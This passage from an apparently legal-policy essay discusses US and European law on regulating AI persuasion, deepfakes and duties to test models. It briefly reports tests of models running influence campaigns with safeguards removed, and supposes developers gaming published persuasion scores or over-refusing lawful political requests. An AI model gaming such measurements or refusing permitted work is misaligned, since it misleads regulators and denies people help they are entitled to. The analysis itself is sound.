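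A developer that relies on this argument should also have to show that the other model is comparable. Persuasiveness in one conversation is only part of the comparison, because someone also has to plan and run an influence campaign. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards removed, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and even they would have needed substantial human direction. Safeguards on frontier models may therefore do more to prevent automated campaigns than to prevent persuasive writing, at least until open models catch up.

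### US rulings on deepfakes and compelled disclosure

A company may restrict political uses of its own product, but a US law requiring it to do so would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that depend on what someone says. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

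Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento applied this test in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). California had prohibited materially deceptive audio and video of candidates likely to harm their electoral prospects, and several satirists had sued. Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections, which California has a compelling interest in protecting. But he struck the law down because the state had narrower options, such as punishing lies about when and where to vote or paying for public education about AI. The law also banned only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

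California argued that the fakes caused harm because people made them to deceive and manipulate voters. Mendez replied that this intent is not enough, since the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies. Fraud is different because it requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer an injury. The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation requires neither, so a US ban that copied it would probably fail for the same reason.

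In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a similar Hawaii law on deceptive media that risked changing voting behaviour (The Washington Times, 2026). Mendez also rejected a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. He based that decision on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, rather than on free speech. A developer whose own model writes the material may not get the same protection.

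These district court decisions don't bind other courts, and they concern people who publish. Whether a model's own output is protected speech is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the company's chatbot output as protected speech.

Two preliminary rulings from 2024 are closer to a duty to test, because they concern laws that required companies to report or assess something. Both came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The court thought this requirement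 would make companies act as censors for the state.

### How European law balances expression

European courts also protect political speech, but they weigh it against other rights. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect the rights of others. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be proportionate.

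In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The court accepted that the ban could stop wealthy groups from dominating public debate, even though the advertiser in the case was an animal protection group. A US court would almost certainly have struck down the ban.

Under the European approach, a duty to test models for manipulation is fairly easy to defend, because testing interferes little with anyone's speech. The recitals of the EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, say that measures should be proportionate to the risk and encourage methods that target a specific risk while preserving beneficial abilities. Their example concerns biomedical research, but the same principle would favour looking for networks of fake accounts over training a model to refuse political requests.

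The drawback of balancing is that it leaves much to the regulator. Under the Act, a developer can be fined for managing systemic risk badly but not for refusing to help a lawful campaign, so a cautious company may block too much. Similarly, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with new labelling and targeting rules that took effect in October 2025. The rules didn't ban those advertisements, but honest campaigns lost two of their main ways to reach voters.

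### Whether a duty to test restricts speech

One argument that rules on manipulation need not block lawful persuasion is that a law could require a developer to run an experiment and publish the result, then let it release the model unchanged. Such a law would not restrict what users can say, just as crash-test requirements for cars don't restrict where people can drive.

Supporters can also cite a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, which made it easier for governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. "A conversation with this model moved opinion by nine points on average" is a factual statement about a product. Mendez's preference for public education over censorship also supports disclosure, since voters and researchers could use the figure to protect themselves without the state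 removing any speech.

One argument against rules on manipulation is that deciding what counts as manipulation can require political judgments. Measuring how far opinions move is neutral, but counting misleading claims about immigration or abortion requires someone to decide which claims are misleading. If a regulator makes or approves those decisions, the state is taking a position on political questions. A rule that makes a company describe its model as manipulative also makes it state an opinion it may not hold, which was part of the problem with California's reporting rules for social media.

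A duty to test can also lead to restrictions indirectly. Under the EU code, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk must add safeguards or hold the model back, so what the model may say depends on the measurement. Even without that obligation, a developer could improve its published score by making the model decline political subjects. Officials who disliked a chatbot's politics could demand more tests or call its results alarming. AI companies have reason to fear this because, as Bernard notes, they already face accusations of bias against conservatives.

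In a US court, these objections would probably defeat a rule that capped political persuasion. They are weaker against a duty to report how far a model moves opinion, or how often it leads people to wrong answers on questions with undisputed answers. A legislature could also make developers publish how often their models refuse lawful political requests, which Anthropic's paired test can measure. A company that made its model avoid politics would then report less persuasion but more refusals. The *NetChoice* ruling leaves some doubt about even this modest duty, but the duty would be much easier to defend if developers were not also required to reduce the risk.
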